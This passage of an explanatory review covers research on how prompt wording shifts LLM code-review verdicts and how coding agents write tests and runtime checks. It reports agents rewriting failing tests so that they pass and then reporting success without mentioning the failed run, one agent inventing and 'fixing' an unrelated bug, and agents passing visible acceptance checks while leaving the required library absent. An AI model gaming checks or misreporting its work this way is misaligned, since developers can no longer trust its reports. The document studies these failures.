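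The two groups overlap. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events, belong to the pattern group and had a gap of 27.50 points, while information exposure belongs to the reasoning group and had a gap of 14.33. Under the prompts about consequences, the two groups had nearly equal averages, 25.72 and 24.81. In these prompts, the statement about false alarms suppressed the detection of even those faults that models usually catch easily.

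### Repeated runs and significance tests

The framing results are unlikely to be due to chance. Shahriar and colleagues applied a paired significance test (McNemar's) to 144 recall gaps across the three languages, and 133 were significant, including all 48 framing gaps. Framing also had the largest effect relative to each model's neutral recall, with an average change of 33.2%, compared with 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for descriptions of the author.

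The experiment was repeated three times on a subset of 180 vulnerable and 180 benign functions, without Gemini, which took too long. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 37 of 42 recall gaps, and again none of the exceptions involved framing. Recall gaps had an average standard deviation of 3.33 points between runs. That is small compared with most of the framing gaps, although Gemini's framing gap of 5.56 points would have been the most interesting to repeat. The average gap changed by little more than a point when the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, was set to zero.

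### Are the two instructions equivalent?

The tests show that the wording changed the models' verdicts, but not that the models were wrong to change them. Shahriar and colleagues say that their verify and find-failures instructions are not logically equivalent, because verifying adherence and identifying violations are different tasks. The word "potential" in the find-failures instruction adds to the difference. A model that takes it literally should report code that might break a guideline, whereas the verify instruction doesn't mention possible violations. Some of the extra flags may come from that word.

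Another experiment used questions that were much closer to equivalent. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLM judges whether an item had a property and, separately, whether it lacked that property, such as whether a response was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The questions covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar, and whether a response helped someone do something prohibited.

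All 14 judges sometimes contradicted themselves, on average 5.69% of the time for GPT-5-mini, 5.77% for GPT-5 and 66% for LLaMA 3.2 1B, a very small model. LLaMA models tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, while OpenAI's models tended to reject it. Either habit can lead a judge to call a text toxic or non-toxic, depending on which the question proposes, so neither is a general readiness to find fault.

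LLaMA 3.3 was tested in both experiments. Its average contradiction rate in Hwang and colleagues' study was about 8%, whereas its recall and false positive gaps for code were 30 and 26 points. The difference in behaviour may be even larger, because the contradiction rate counts changes in both directions while a gap counts only the net change. The materials were different, and vulnerable code is probably harder to judge than grammar. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the gap in the code experiment may come from giving the model a different task, and only part from positive or negative wording.

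Shahriar and colleagues answer a related objection, that some of the context is useful information. A junior developer's code might deserve closer inspection, so a model that finds more faults in it is behaving sensibly. They reply that closer inspection of benign code would find nothing, so the false positive rate should not change, but it rose almost as much as recall. They add that when the prompt described an expert author, models often missed vulnerabilities they had caught under the neutral prompt, even though the code still contained them.

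The reply is convincing against the claim that the cues made the models look more carefully, and the invented explanations also count against it. But if beginners' code really contains more faults, a reviewer has reason to flag more of it without looking any harder, and both recall and false positives will rise. The reply also doesn't settle the case of the verify and find-failures instructions, which contain no information about the code. A model could reasonably take the difference in what they ask for as a sign of which errors matter more. Verdicts alone can't show whether the models had such a reason or merely followed the tone of the prompt.

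### Newer models and false notes

The study's commercial models, GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now have successors. Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but tested each on only about 30 requests, and their prompts concerned refusals. Liu and Gao offer a closer comparison, testing newer models on functions from PrimeVul, but they varied notes about the code and kept the instruction fixed.

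Liu and Gao's notes resembled the output of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes on vulnerable functions falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and some on fixed functions falsely stated that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared the verdicts with those the same models gave after reading true notes about the same operations. If the notes only raised or lowered the models' readiness to report a vulnerability, both kinds of false note should have moved verdicts towards their claims by similar amounts.

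One DeepSeek model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms made it more accurate on the fixed functions, of which it correctly cleared 79%, up from 67%. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The paper's explanation is that an alarm about a missing check leads the model to look for the check and find it, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to move on.

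Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven further models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. Six of the seven models showed the asymmetry. Recent models therefore still change their verdicts on the same code when the surrounding text changes, but willingness to flag doesn't explain every change. A model can check a note about a particular line against the code, but an instruction to identify violations makes no claim to check, so willingness to flag may still explain the effect of instructions.

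### Other limits of the experiment

The labels may contain errors. A fixed function no longer has the known vulnerability, but it may have another that nobody has recorded, and a model that reports it will seem to have raised a false alarm. Careful checking doesn't remove this problem. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 apparent false alarms on mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, and judged 82% of the alarms to be simply wrong, which leaves some doubt about the rest. Unrecorded faults would make false positive rates look too high and make recall and false positives appear to rise together more closely than they do.

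The required answer format may also have affected the results. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-word limit on explanations may constrain a model's reasoning. The prompt also told models to write nothing before the answer, and the verdict came before the explanation, so a model could not reason in writing before giving its verdict. More reasoning might not have helped much, however. Liu and Gao asked models to reason step by step about similar functions and compared a DeepSeek model with and without its built-in reasoning mode. The reasoning mode raised recall from 45% to 78%, but it also raised the false positive rate from about 27% to 64%. Neither study tested whether longer reasoning narrows the gap between the verify and find-failures instructions.

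That gap was also measured with only one pair of sentences, and the effect of a wording change can shrink on new code. When Liu and Gao presented a tool's assurances as claims to verify, a model's recall under false assurances rose by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose that wording. On 192 new pairs of functions, the gain was 7 points and no longer significant. Shahriar and colleagues' result is more robust because it appears in eight models and three languages, but other verify and find-failures instructions could produce larger or smaller gaps.

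Each model saw one complete function and gave one verdict. It had no tools and no choice about what to examine, so the average gap of about 20 points reflects only how the models judged and reported the code they were given.

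## Why do agents asked to write tests return tests that pass?

An agent with tools can run the tests it writes, look at the results and rewrite the ones that fail. If it keeps going until everything passes, the final result is little evidence that the software works, because the agent has adjusted the tests to fit the software's behavior. A passing test shows only that the software does what the test requires, so its value depends on where the agent got that requirement.

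### A checkout page that applies a discount twice

Suppose an online shop's checkout page applies the discount code SAVE10 twice. The code should take 10% off, but a customer with £100 of goods gets a total of £81 instead of £90. The shop's owner asks an agent to write tests for the checkout.

The agent opens the page in a browser, fills a basket with £100 of goods, enters the code and sees "Total: £81.00". To turn this into a test, it needs an assertion, a line of code that fails the test if a result differs from an expected value. The agent has just seen a total of £81, so it asserts that the total is £81. When it runs the test, the page shows £81 again and the test passes.

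A more careful agent might work out the total from the description of the code and write a test asserting that it is £90. The test fails, which shows that the page and the test disagree but not which is wrong. The agent has some reason to suspect its test, since new tests often fail because of a misspelled button name or a page that hasn't finished loading. If the agent sees its job as delivering tests that run, it can change 90 to 81 or delete the test. It then truthfully reports that all 12 checkout tests pass, but leaves out the failed run, which was evidence of the fault.

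When a developer later finds and fixes the double discount, the page shows £90 and the test that requires £81 fails. The developer then has to work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong from the start.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, describe the same difference between people and machines. Developers whose new test fails investigate both the test and the code, whereas LLM-based test generators treat the code as correct and repair or discard the test. The three researchers sort tests into four kinds by running each on a faulty and a correct version of the software. Applied to the checkout, their scheme looks like this:

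| What the test requires | Faulty page (£81) | Correct page (£90) | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is £90 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| The total is £81 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| The total is less than £100 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| The total is £95 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

An agent that keeps only passing tests may keep fault-enforcing tests and weak tests, but never a fault-revealing one, because that would fail on the current page. Its whole suite will therefore pass no matter how many faults the page has.

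### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a result is correct. The first agent used the page itself as its oracle, so its test could not find a fault in the page's arithmetic. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a rule that reflects what the software should do, when its actual behavior is easiest to consult.

Some faults are easy to recognise without knowing the software's purpose. No program should crash or run out of memory, and testers call this general knowledge the implicit oracle. A double discount doesn't crash anything, so to recognise it the agent has to know the shop's intentions, which may be vague or unwritten. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) add in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* that two engineers may disagree about what a program should do, in which case there is no single correct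 oracle to find. For example, one engineer at the shop might think SAVE10 is meant to combine with an automatic 10% discount for new customers.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, lists exact results, properties, relations between several runs, and human judgments as forms an oracle can take. For the checkout, these could be a total of £90, a total that is never negative, a rule that a basket with the code costs 90% of the same basket without it, or an answer from the shop's owner. The review distinguishes an oracle's form, which determines which behaviours a test can express, from the evidence behind it, which is the reason to accept the expected result. An agent that tested the relation between two baskets but took the ratio from the page would write 81% and repeat the mistake, even though such a test seems more thorough than checking a single total.

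An oracle can also be too strict. The review's example is a sorting test that requires items with equal values to appear in a particular order, when nobody promised that order. Such a test may fail on a working program, and an agent is right to repair the test. This is one reason a flat ban on changing failed tests would not solve the problem.

Much of the information a model uses to write a test often comes from the code being tested. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 approaches that use LLMs to write test oracles, and 75% of them include the program under test in the prompt. This helps the model understand what it is testing, but it also shows the model the wrong answer when the code has a bug.

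Older test generators, such as EvoSuite for Java, were designed to treat the program's current behaviour as correct. Researchers hoped that LLMs would do better, because a model can infer a programmer's intentions from names and comments. An early experiment gave limited support to that hope. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models, all since superseded, on correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects. The models were more likely to write assertions that matched what the code did than what it was supposed to do. They performed up to 15.4% better when the tests used names chosen by developers instead of EvoSuite's automatic ones, so names carry some information about intent. An agent would have more reason to doubt £81 from a function called `apply_discount_once` than from one called `calc2`.

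### How often do generated tests lock in a fault?

Charoosaei and his co-authors measured this on 145 pull requests from three open-source Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in the changed code, such as a reversed comparison or a different constant. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and an LLM could write a test that exposed it when given both the faulty code and the original to compare. Each fault therefore resembled a mistake that a developer could merge unnoticed but a good test could catch.

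Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote a test for each faulty version. It saw the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that passed and ran the changed lines. Ordinary tools discard a test that still fails at this point, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to see what they would have revealed.

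| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests, which record the fault as correct behaviour, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing tests, all of which an ordinary tool would have discarded because they failed on the faulty code. But weak tests, which don't touch the fault at all, were the most common kind in all three projects. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, and so would have reached a developer, about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas were fault-enforcing. So when a suite passed despite a fault, the tests had usually overlooked it.

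One fault planted in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so that calling a function with its default settings raised an error. A person would probably suspect a function that fails on its default settings, but the model treated the error as intended and wrote a test that requires it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project, expected an error of some kind.

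The researchers also replayed each project's later history with the fault and its test in place, and 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still accepted their fault at the end. Nearly all the others no longer did because a later change had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The percentages don't estimate how often an agent would write a test that treats a fault as correct behaviour on an ordinary website, because the faults were artificial, the selection favoured faults that existing tests miss, and only one model wrote the tests. No group in the experiment was told to find bugs, either. The experiment shows what happens when a procedure requires a passing test, but not whether the words "create tests" lead an agent to follow such a procedure. The forum tester's agents may have worked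 this way, but the thread doesn't describe what they did with failing tests.

Agents may respond to visible checks in a similar way when they write the software itself. In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, agents that could see the acceptance tests scored almost perfectly, but they put the tested behaviour in a demo page and left the reusable library they were supposed to build "dead or absent". Training that rewards passing checks could encourage both habits.

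### Hardening tests and catching tests

A test that records current behaviour can catch regressions, which are changes that break something that was working. If the checkout correctly shows £90 today, a test that requires £90 will fail as soon as somebody introduces a double discount. Developers want many passing tests so that they are warned of such breaks. An agent can write these tests while knowing very little about what the shop intends, provided the current page is correct.

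Harman and his co-authors define a hardening test as one that passes on the current version of the code and would correctly fail on at least one possible faulty version in the future. A catching test fails on the current version and may reveal a fault that is already there. Each definition has a weak and a strong form, and the strong form requires the test's result on the current version to be correct.

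The test that requires £81 is a hardening test only in the weak sense. It would catch a later change that applied the discount three times, but it should fail now. Harman and colleagues give a subtler example. A new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers, and a test checks this with the Python expression `not locs`. That expression is true for an empty list, but also for `None`, which Python uses to represent the absence of a value. If a bug sets the suppliers to `None`, the test passes, and people believe the program is more correct than it is. A better test would check that the list exists and has a length of zero.

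To reduce this risk, Meta's system shows each generated hardening test to an engineer, who confirms that the test should pass before it is added to the suite. The engineer supplies the part of the oracle that can't be derived from the code. Harman and his co-authors argue that test generation has otherwise fallen into a "Regression Only Trap", because tests that must pass on the current version can't catch bugs introduced in that version.

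*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this problem. It generates tests when an engineer submits a change, and looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. If the checkout showed £90 before a change and £81 after it, a test that requires £90 would meet both conditions. The failure could mean that the change introduced a bug or that the shop meant to change its prices.

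The researchers compared several ways of generating these tests. One treated the change as if it were a bug and wrote tests to distinguish the new version from the old. Another inferred the change's purpose from the code, title and summary, then listed ways that an attempt to achieve it could go wrong. It built versions of the program with those faults, wrote tests that could detect them, and ran those tests on the real change. For comparison, the researchers also used two of Meta's hardening generators, which had no information about the change.

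| Method | Tests generated | Tests that passed before the change and failed after it | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening, no coverage requirement | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening, guided by artificial faults | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Catching, treats the change as a bug | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Catching, infers purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Treating the change as a bug produced only slightly more failing tests than the more productive hardening method. Considering what the engineer was trying to do and how it might fail produced a larger gain. But most of the failures did not reveal bugs. Many came from brittle tests, such as those that required a function to run a certain number of times or incorrectly imitated another part of the system.

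After filtering the results with fixed rules, LLM judges and human reviewers, Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 suspected bugs. The engineers confirmed 8 of them, a precision of 19.5%, and 4 of those 8 would have caused serious failures. The researchers described each change in behaviour and asked whether it was intended, so the engineers didn't have to read any test code. For the checkout, an engineer might be told that a £100 basket with SAVE10 used to cost £90 and now costs £81. Engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss a false alarm, so it made sense to report suspicions that would probably turn out to be wrong. The study doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed.

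Comparing versions also misses faults that both versions share. If the checkout has always applied the discount twice, the old and new versions both show £81, and a test based on the old version passes on both. Finding that fault requires evidence from outside the code, such as the shop's written terms.

In these terms, the forum tester's "create tests" is most naturally read as a request for hardening tests, and "find bugs" as a request for something closer to catching tests. But this distinction doesn't by itself explain why an agent chooses tests that overlook a fault. The most useful evidence on that question comes from a different kind of check.

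### Runtime checks that stay silent

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program and then leave it to run without a model watching each step. Some of the programs included runtime checks, code that monitors the program while it runs and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. An alarm can call the agent back to repair the program.

The programs worked in five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that needs more or fewer servers as demand changes, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. Most of the main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Parts of the study were repeated with Claude Code and five open models. The agents ran their programs, studied the failures and revised the code, and they generally reached high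 scores. Only the task score determined which version was kept, so nothing rewarded good checks.

The standard instructions did tell the agent to write down each condition its rules relied on, including what actions cost and achieve, and to add a check for it. They also warned that an assumption is uninformative if nothing ever contradicts it in a changed game.

The researchers then changed the environment without touching the program. They counted a failure when the program kept less than half of its original performance, and counted it as missed when the program's checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten trial runs. Codex's checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% in the online service and 89% in AppWorld, but caught all eight in Craftax.

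One of the misses shows that a correct check can miss a change when the event it tests never happens. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. A Codex program checked that touching a diver added one diver to the number on board. The researchers' change made divers swim away from the submarine, so the submarine never touched one. The check therefore reported no failure, even though rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero. The other checks, on steering, firing and oxygen, all passed.

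The failures were fairly easy to see from outside the program. A one-line rule that raises an alarm when successes fall below half the usual level missed only 7% of the Seaquest failures. The agents could also fix most of the failures. When called back without being told what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld.

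The checks missed so much because they covered the wrong quantities. When the researchers kept the programs fixed and added checks on other quantities in the records, an average of about seven relevant ones per failure, misses in Seaquest fell from 52% to 4%. Adding the same number of irrelevant quantities barely changed the misses. Changing the alarm threshold on the original checks never gave a usable alarm, because those checks also failed during normal play.

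### What changed when the agent knew the purpose

Cao and colleagues then added one paragraph to the instructions, telling the agent that the program would run alone in an environment that might change without notice, and that only a broken check could call the agent back. If the program stopped achieving its mission and no check broke, "nobody is called and the program keeps failing". They also told the agent that an alarm in an unchanged environment would call it for nothing.

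Both groups of agents had to write the same kind of program with the same kind of checks, and neither had to confirm that something worked or list its faults. The comparison therefore does not test a verify instruction against a find-failures instruction. The paragraph states what the checks are for and tells the agent to make them fail whenever the program can no longer do its job, so it gives some direction about what to detect as well as why.

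In each of two domains, the researchers compared 16 new Codex programs written under the standard instructions with 16 written under the "informed" instructions, which include the extra paragraph. The table's third column covers changed environments in which the program kept at least half of its performance, so no alarm was needed.

| Programs | Failures missed | Alarms while the program still worked | Alarms with no change |
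|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, standard | 69% | 11% | 6% |
| Seaquest, informed | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| AppWorld, standard | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| AppWorld, informed | 0% | 9% | 0% |

The informed programs checked for different things than the standard ones. In Seaquest, all 16 informed programs checked that the mission was making progress within a time limit, such as delivering six divers within a certain period, and none of the standard programs did. This kind of check works even if the agent doesn't know what might go wrong, because almost anything that ruins the mission also stops the deliveries. When the researchers left the progress checks out of the calculation, the informed programs missed 70% of their failures, about the same share as the standard ones. Their checks on steering, pickup and firing were no better than those in the standard programs.

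An AppWorld program can't observe whether its report is correct, so it can't track its progress this way. The informed programs instead got the same information in two ways and checked that the results agreed. For example, they compared the service's filtered list with one they had filtered themselves from the full list. The same approach would help with the checkout page. An agent unsure of the right total can still check that the basket price minus the discount shown equals the total shown. A page that shows "Discount: £10" next to a total of £81 would fail that check.

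These results differ from the one-for-one shift in code verdicts because the Seaquest programs caught many more failures with almost no increase in alarms while the program still worked. If failing programs count as faulty items and still-working programs as sound ones, d' is about 0.7 for the standard checks and 2.7 for the informed ones. The comparison is rough because each group of programs had its own failures, but it suggests that changing the instruction can improve detection when the agent can choose what to examine, which the models in the code experiment could not do.

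Before collecting the Seaquest data, the researchers recorded in writing their prediction that the informed checks would still miss at least 30% of failures. For AppWorld, they predicted at least half. The checks missed 6% in Seaquest and 0% in AppWorld. Because these predictions were wrong, it is harder to suspect that the researchers designed the test to produce the effect.

They also gave a third group of Codex sessions a tool for trying out their Seaquest checks in changed versions of the game. This group missed 17% of the failures, so practising did not improve on the paragraph alone. In AppWorld, the better checks led to more correct reports. In replays of ten-day runs where the service changed before the fourth day, the standard programs delivered 36% of the correct reports they would have delivered without the change, and the informed programs delivered 90%.

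### Open models and requests for broad coverage

The paragraph was much less useful to three open models in AppWorld. Qwen3.8-27B missed 84% of its failures with the paragraph and 94% without it. Gemma-4-31B missed 100% with it and 86% without it. Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87% with it and 51% without it, but the 51% is misleading because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day whether or not anything was wrong. Knowing the purpose of a check seems to help an agent only if it can work out what to examine.

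Asking for more thorough checks was not a good substitute. In a separate experiment, the Codex agents wrote monitors for their finished Seaquest programs. Monitors written from a plain request missed 25% of the failures and raised an alarm in 0.8% of unchanged games. When the request was to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games, probably because almost every normal game went outside at least one of the many ranges.

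A further instruction warned the agents that ranges from a few games are too narrow, and required them to test their monitors on at least four held-out normal games. Every monitor passed its agent's final test without an alarm, but the false-alarm rate in the researchers' own games was still 99.6%. The tests passed even though the monitors were useless, because the few games the agents tested on did not represent normal play well enough.

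Agents that saw up to three recordings of their own program failing wrote slightly better monitors, which missed 19% of the failures under new changes, compared with 28% for the plain request. That comparison includes reruns of three sessions that had crashed for technical reasons. Under the registered rule, which counted crashed sessions as never raising an alarm, the improvement was only 4 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

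The added paragraph had a large effect, but the evidence comes from one capable agent and two domains. The estimates are also imprecise because a few environmental changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, the 95% interval for missed failures runs from 37% to 93% for the standard checks and from 0% to 21% for the informed ones. Separate Codex sessions wrote the environmental changes, which might have made them easier for Codex to anticipate. But the result was similar under nine changes that the researchers wrote themselves, where misses fell from 38% to 4%.

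It is also unclear which part of the paragraph mattered, because the researchers did not test its parts separately. The standard AppWorld instructions already said that the program would run alone, that nobody would check its reports and that a failed check would raise an alarm, and Codex still missed 95% of the failures. The improvement must have come from something else in the paragraph, perhaps the warning about unannounced changes, the statement that nothing else would call the agent back, or the direction to cover any failure "whatever the reason". The informed AppWorld programs were also nearly three times as long as the standard ones, and on ordinary days 96% of their reports were correct, compared with 100% for the standard programs.

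## What goes wrong when the instruction assumes a fault?

"Find the bugs on this site" implies that the site has bugs. If an agent searches properly and finds none, its correct, empty report can look like a failed task. The instruction also doesn't define "bug", so the agent has to apply its own idea of how the site should behave. Both problems can lead an agent to report faults that a developer then rejects.

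### Four kinds of reported fault

A finding about the ticket site could be any of these:

| Kind of finding | Example |
|---|---|
| A real and important fault | The site sells a return ticket for a date before the outward journey. |
| A real but trivial fault | An old help page misspells "departure". |
| An invented requirement | The agent complains that customers can't pay in instalments, which the owners never offered. |
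| A fault that doesn't exist | The agent reports that the site accepts expired cards, but it rejects them. |

The misspelling is a true finding, even if it's too minor to file. The complaints about instalments and expired cards are both false positives. A developer can settle the claim about expired cards by trying one, but testing the site won't settle the complaint about instalments. The agent described the site's behaviour correctly there, so dismissing the complaint requires knowing what the owners promised.

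An agent told only to "find bugs" has to decide for itself what counts as a bug. A definition can settle some of those decisions in advance. *Active-SWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can fix bugs that nobody has reported, tells its judge model to count only real functional bugs, not formatting, reorganised code or undocumented changes in behaviour.

### Questions that suggest an answer

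Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, measured how models respond when a question suggests an answer. They collected 594 short cases from law, medicine and finance, and experts decided the right answer to each. In one legal case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name. The experts classified this as a question about courts. The researchers gave each case to nine open models in many wordings. Some wordings named the right category, and others named a wrong one, such as "consumer".

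On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time when the wording was neutral, 70–90% when it named the right answer, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Seven of the nine models did worse when the wording named a wrong answer than when it was neutral, and the other two did slightly better.

Naming a wrong answer lowered accuracy more than pointing to misleading evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time when the question named a wrong category. When the question stayed neutral but directed the model to details that favoured a wrong category, it was right 77% of the time. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 61% and 67%.

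The experiment also had GPT-4.1 mini control a simulated robot in 162 household tasks. The effect was much smaller there. The model completed 56% of the work with neutral instructions, 55% with instructions that leaned the right way and 52% with instructions that leaned the wrong way.

"Find the bug in this form" assumes that the form has a bug. If the experiment's results carry over to software, this instruction should help when there is a bug and hurt when there isn't. But the experiment's questions with incorrect assumptions named a particular answer, which makes them closer to "find the memory leak" than to "find bugs". The models in the text tasks also had to answer in a few words without reasoning first, and all were open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

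### When "no change" looks like failure

Seven (2026) argues in *Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are* that telling an agent to "fix this bug" already implies that there is something to fix. The post draws on a result in which one model's success rate rose from 24% to 77% after its instruction changed.

Researchers at ETH Zurich gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code unchanged, though edits to tests and documentation were acceptable. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 24% of cases with an ordinary request, and in 30% when the prompt asked it to reproduce the bug before patching. The rate rose to 77% when the prompt told it to check whether the issue still existed, reproduce it, and fix it only if the reproduction succeeded.

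Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, report a fuller version of the experiment, using 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports. They varied the instruction for two models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone. These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the tasks differ.

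| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, and make no changes if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to gather evidence didn't help unless the instruction also allowed it to do nothing. This may be because Sonnet, when it lacked permission to stop, often changed the code even after recognising that somebody had already fixed the bug. Records of its actions show that it recognised the existing fix in about 80% of tasks with either of the two instructions to reproduce the issue. These figures are approximate because a judge model classified the actions, with about 80% precision and 75% recall against human labels. In one case from the ETH Zurich article, GLM-5 discovered that an earlier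 change had fixed the reported bug, then invented another bug in unrelated code and "fixed" that.

Seven concludes that the ability was there and the instruction unlocked it. Another part of Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment makes this doubtful. They took 150 issues for which a weaker model had written a fix that didn't work, so the agent should have changed the code. This table shows how often the agents changed the code in each situation:

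| Model and instruction | Earlier fix worked (no change needed) | Earlier fix failed (change needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, may leave the code alone | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, may leave the code alone | 11.5% | 6.4% |

Under both instructions, the models changed working fixes at least as often as failed ones. The comparison is rough, because issues that defeated a weaker model are probably harder than average. Permission to make no changes seems to have made the agents less willing to change code but no better at telling when a change was needed, much as the wording did with code verdicts. The permission did no measurable harm on bugs that nobody had yet tried to fix. Sonnet resolved 72.0% of those with the bug report alone and 72.5% with the permission.

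These agents edited code instead of writing reports, and each started from a specific user complaint. Such a complaint gave them more reason to believe something was wrong than a general request to find bugs would have.

### Correct code judged defective

A prompt can push a reviewer towards finding fault without saying that a fault exists. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether code met its written requirement, using more than 700 small programming tasks that each had a correct and a faulty solution. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The longest prompt told the model to explain the problem and fix the code if its answer was no, so only a "no" created further work.

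The table shows how often the models rejected correct solutions in MBPP, the largest of the three collections of tasks. (Jin and Chen call these rejections false negatives, but they are false positives in the terms used here.)

| Model | Yes or no | Plus explanation | Plus explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
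| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect, and Mistral rejected correct code less often. Every model rejected correct code more often with the longest prompt than with the yes-or-no prompt, in all three collections. Jin and Chen give a second set of results for the longest prompt, apparently from a rerun. In those results, every model except Gemini still rejected correct code more often than with the yes-or-no prompt, and Gemini did so less often.

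The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so writing them could not have led a model to answer "no". Asking for a fix seems to have been enough to change the verdict.

The stricter reviews caught few additional faults. On the 164 tasks in HumanEval, another of the collections, GPT-4o accepted 4 faulty solutions and rejected 43 correct ones with the yes-or-no prompt. With the longest prompt, it accepted no faulty solutions but rejected 120 correct ones. The same change of prompt led Claude to catch 3 more faulty solutions and wrongly reject 16 more correct ones.

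Even a correct rejection could mislead the developer. When models rejected faulty code under the longest prompt, their explanations described the symptom correctly more than 90% of the time but identified the type of bug in only 38–75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. Shahriar and colleagues' models also gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts.

To see how many rejections identified a real fault, Jin and Chen ran the original code and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. On MBPP, this cut the average share of correct solutions rejected from 69.0% to 28.9%, because many of the fixes had repaired nothing. But the procedure relied partly on tests that came with the tasks, and a team reviewing new code may not have tests that good.

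The tasks were short, self-contained Python functions, and newer models have since replaced all five reviewer models. The rejection rates may also be somewhat too high. A brief requirement can have several reasonable readings, and a model may have rejected the official solution because it read the requirement differently.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by reason. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14%, the model added a requirement of its own. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

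Inventing requirements may be hard to separate from useful exploration. An agent that goes beyond the ticket site's written examples may try booking a seat for a child travelling alone, a case the owners forgot to handle. It may also decide that the site should refund missed trains, which the owners never promised.

A small preprint from 2026, *When Verification Explores Too Far*, measured both effects. An LLM read a software requirement and wrote checks for it without seeing the program. The experiment varied how much the model could see of the public examples and how closely it had to follow them. Running each check on a program known to be correct helped to show whether the requirement justified it. The table gives the results for one case:

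| Condition | Valid checks | Useful kinds of behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 100% | 1 |
| Baseline | 75% | 2 |
| Most exploratory | 30% | 9 |

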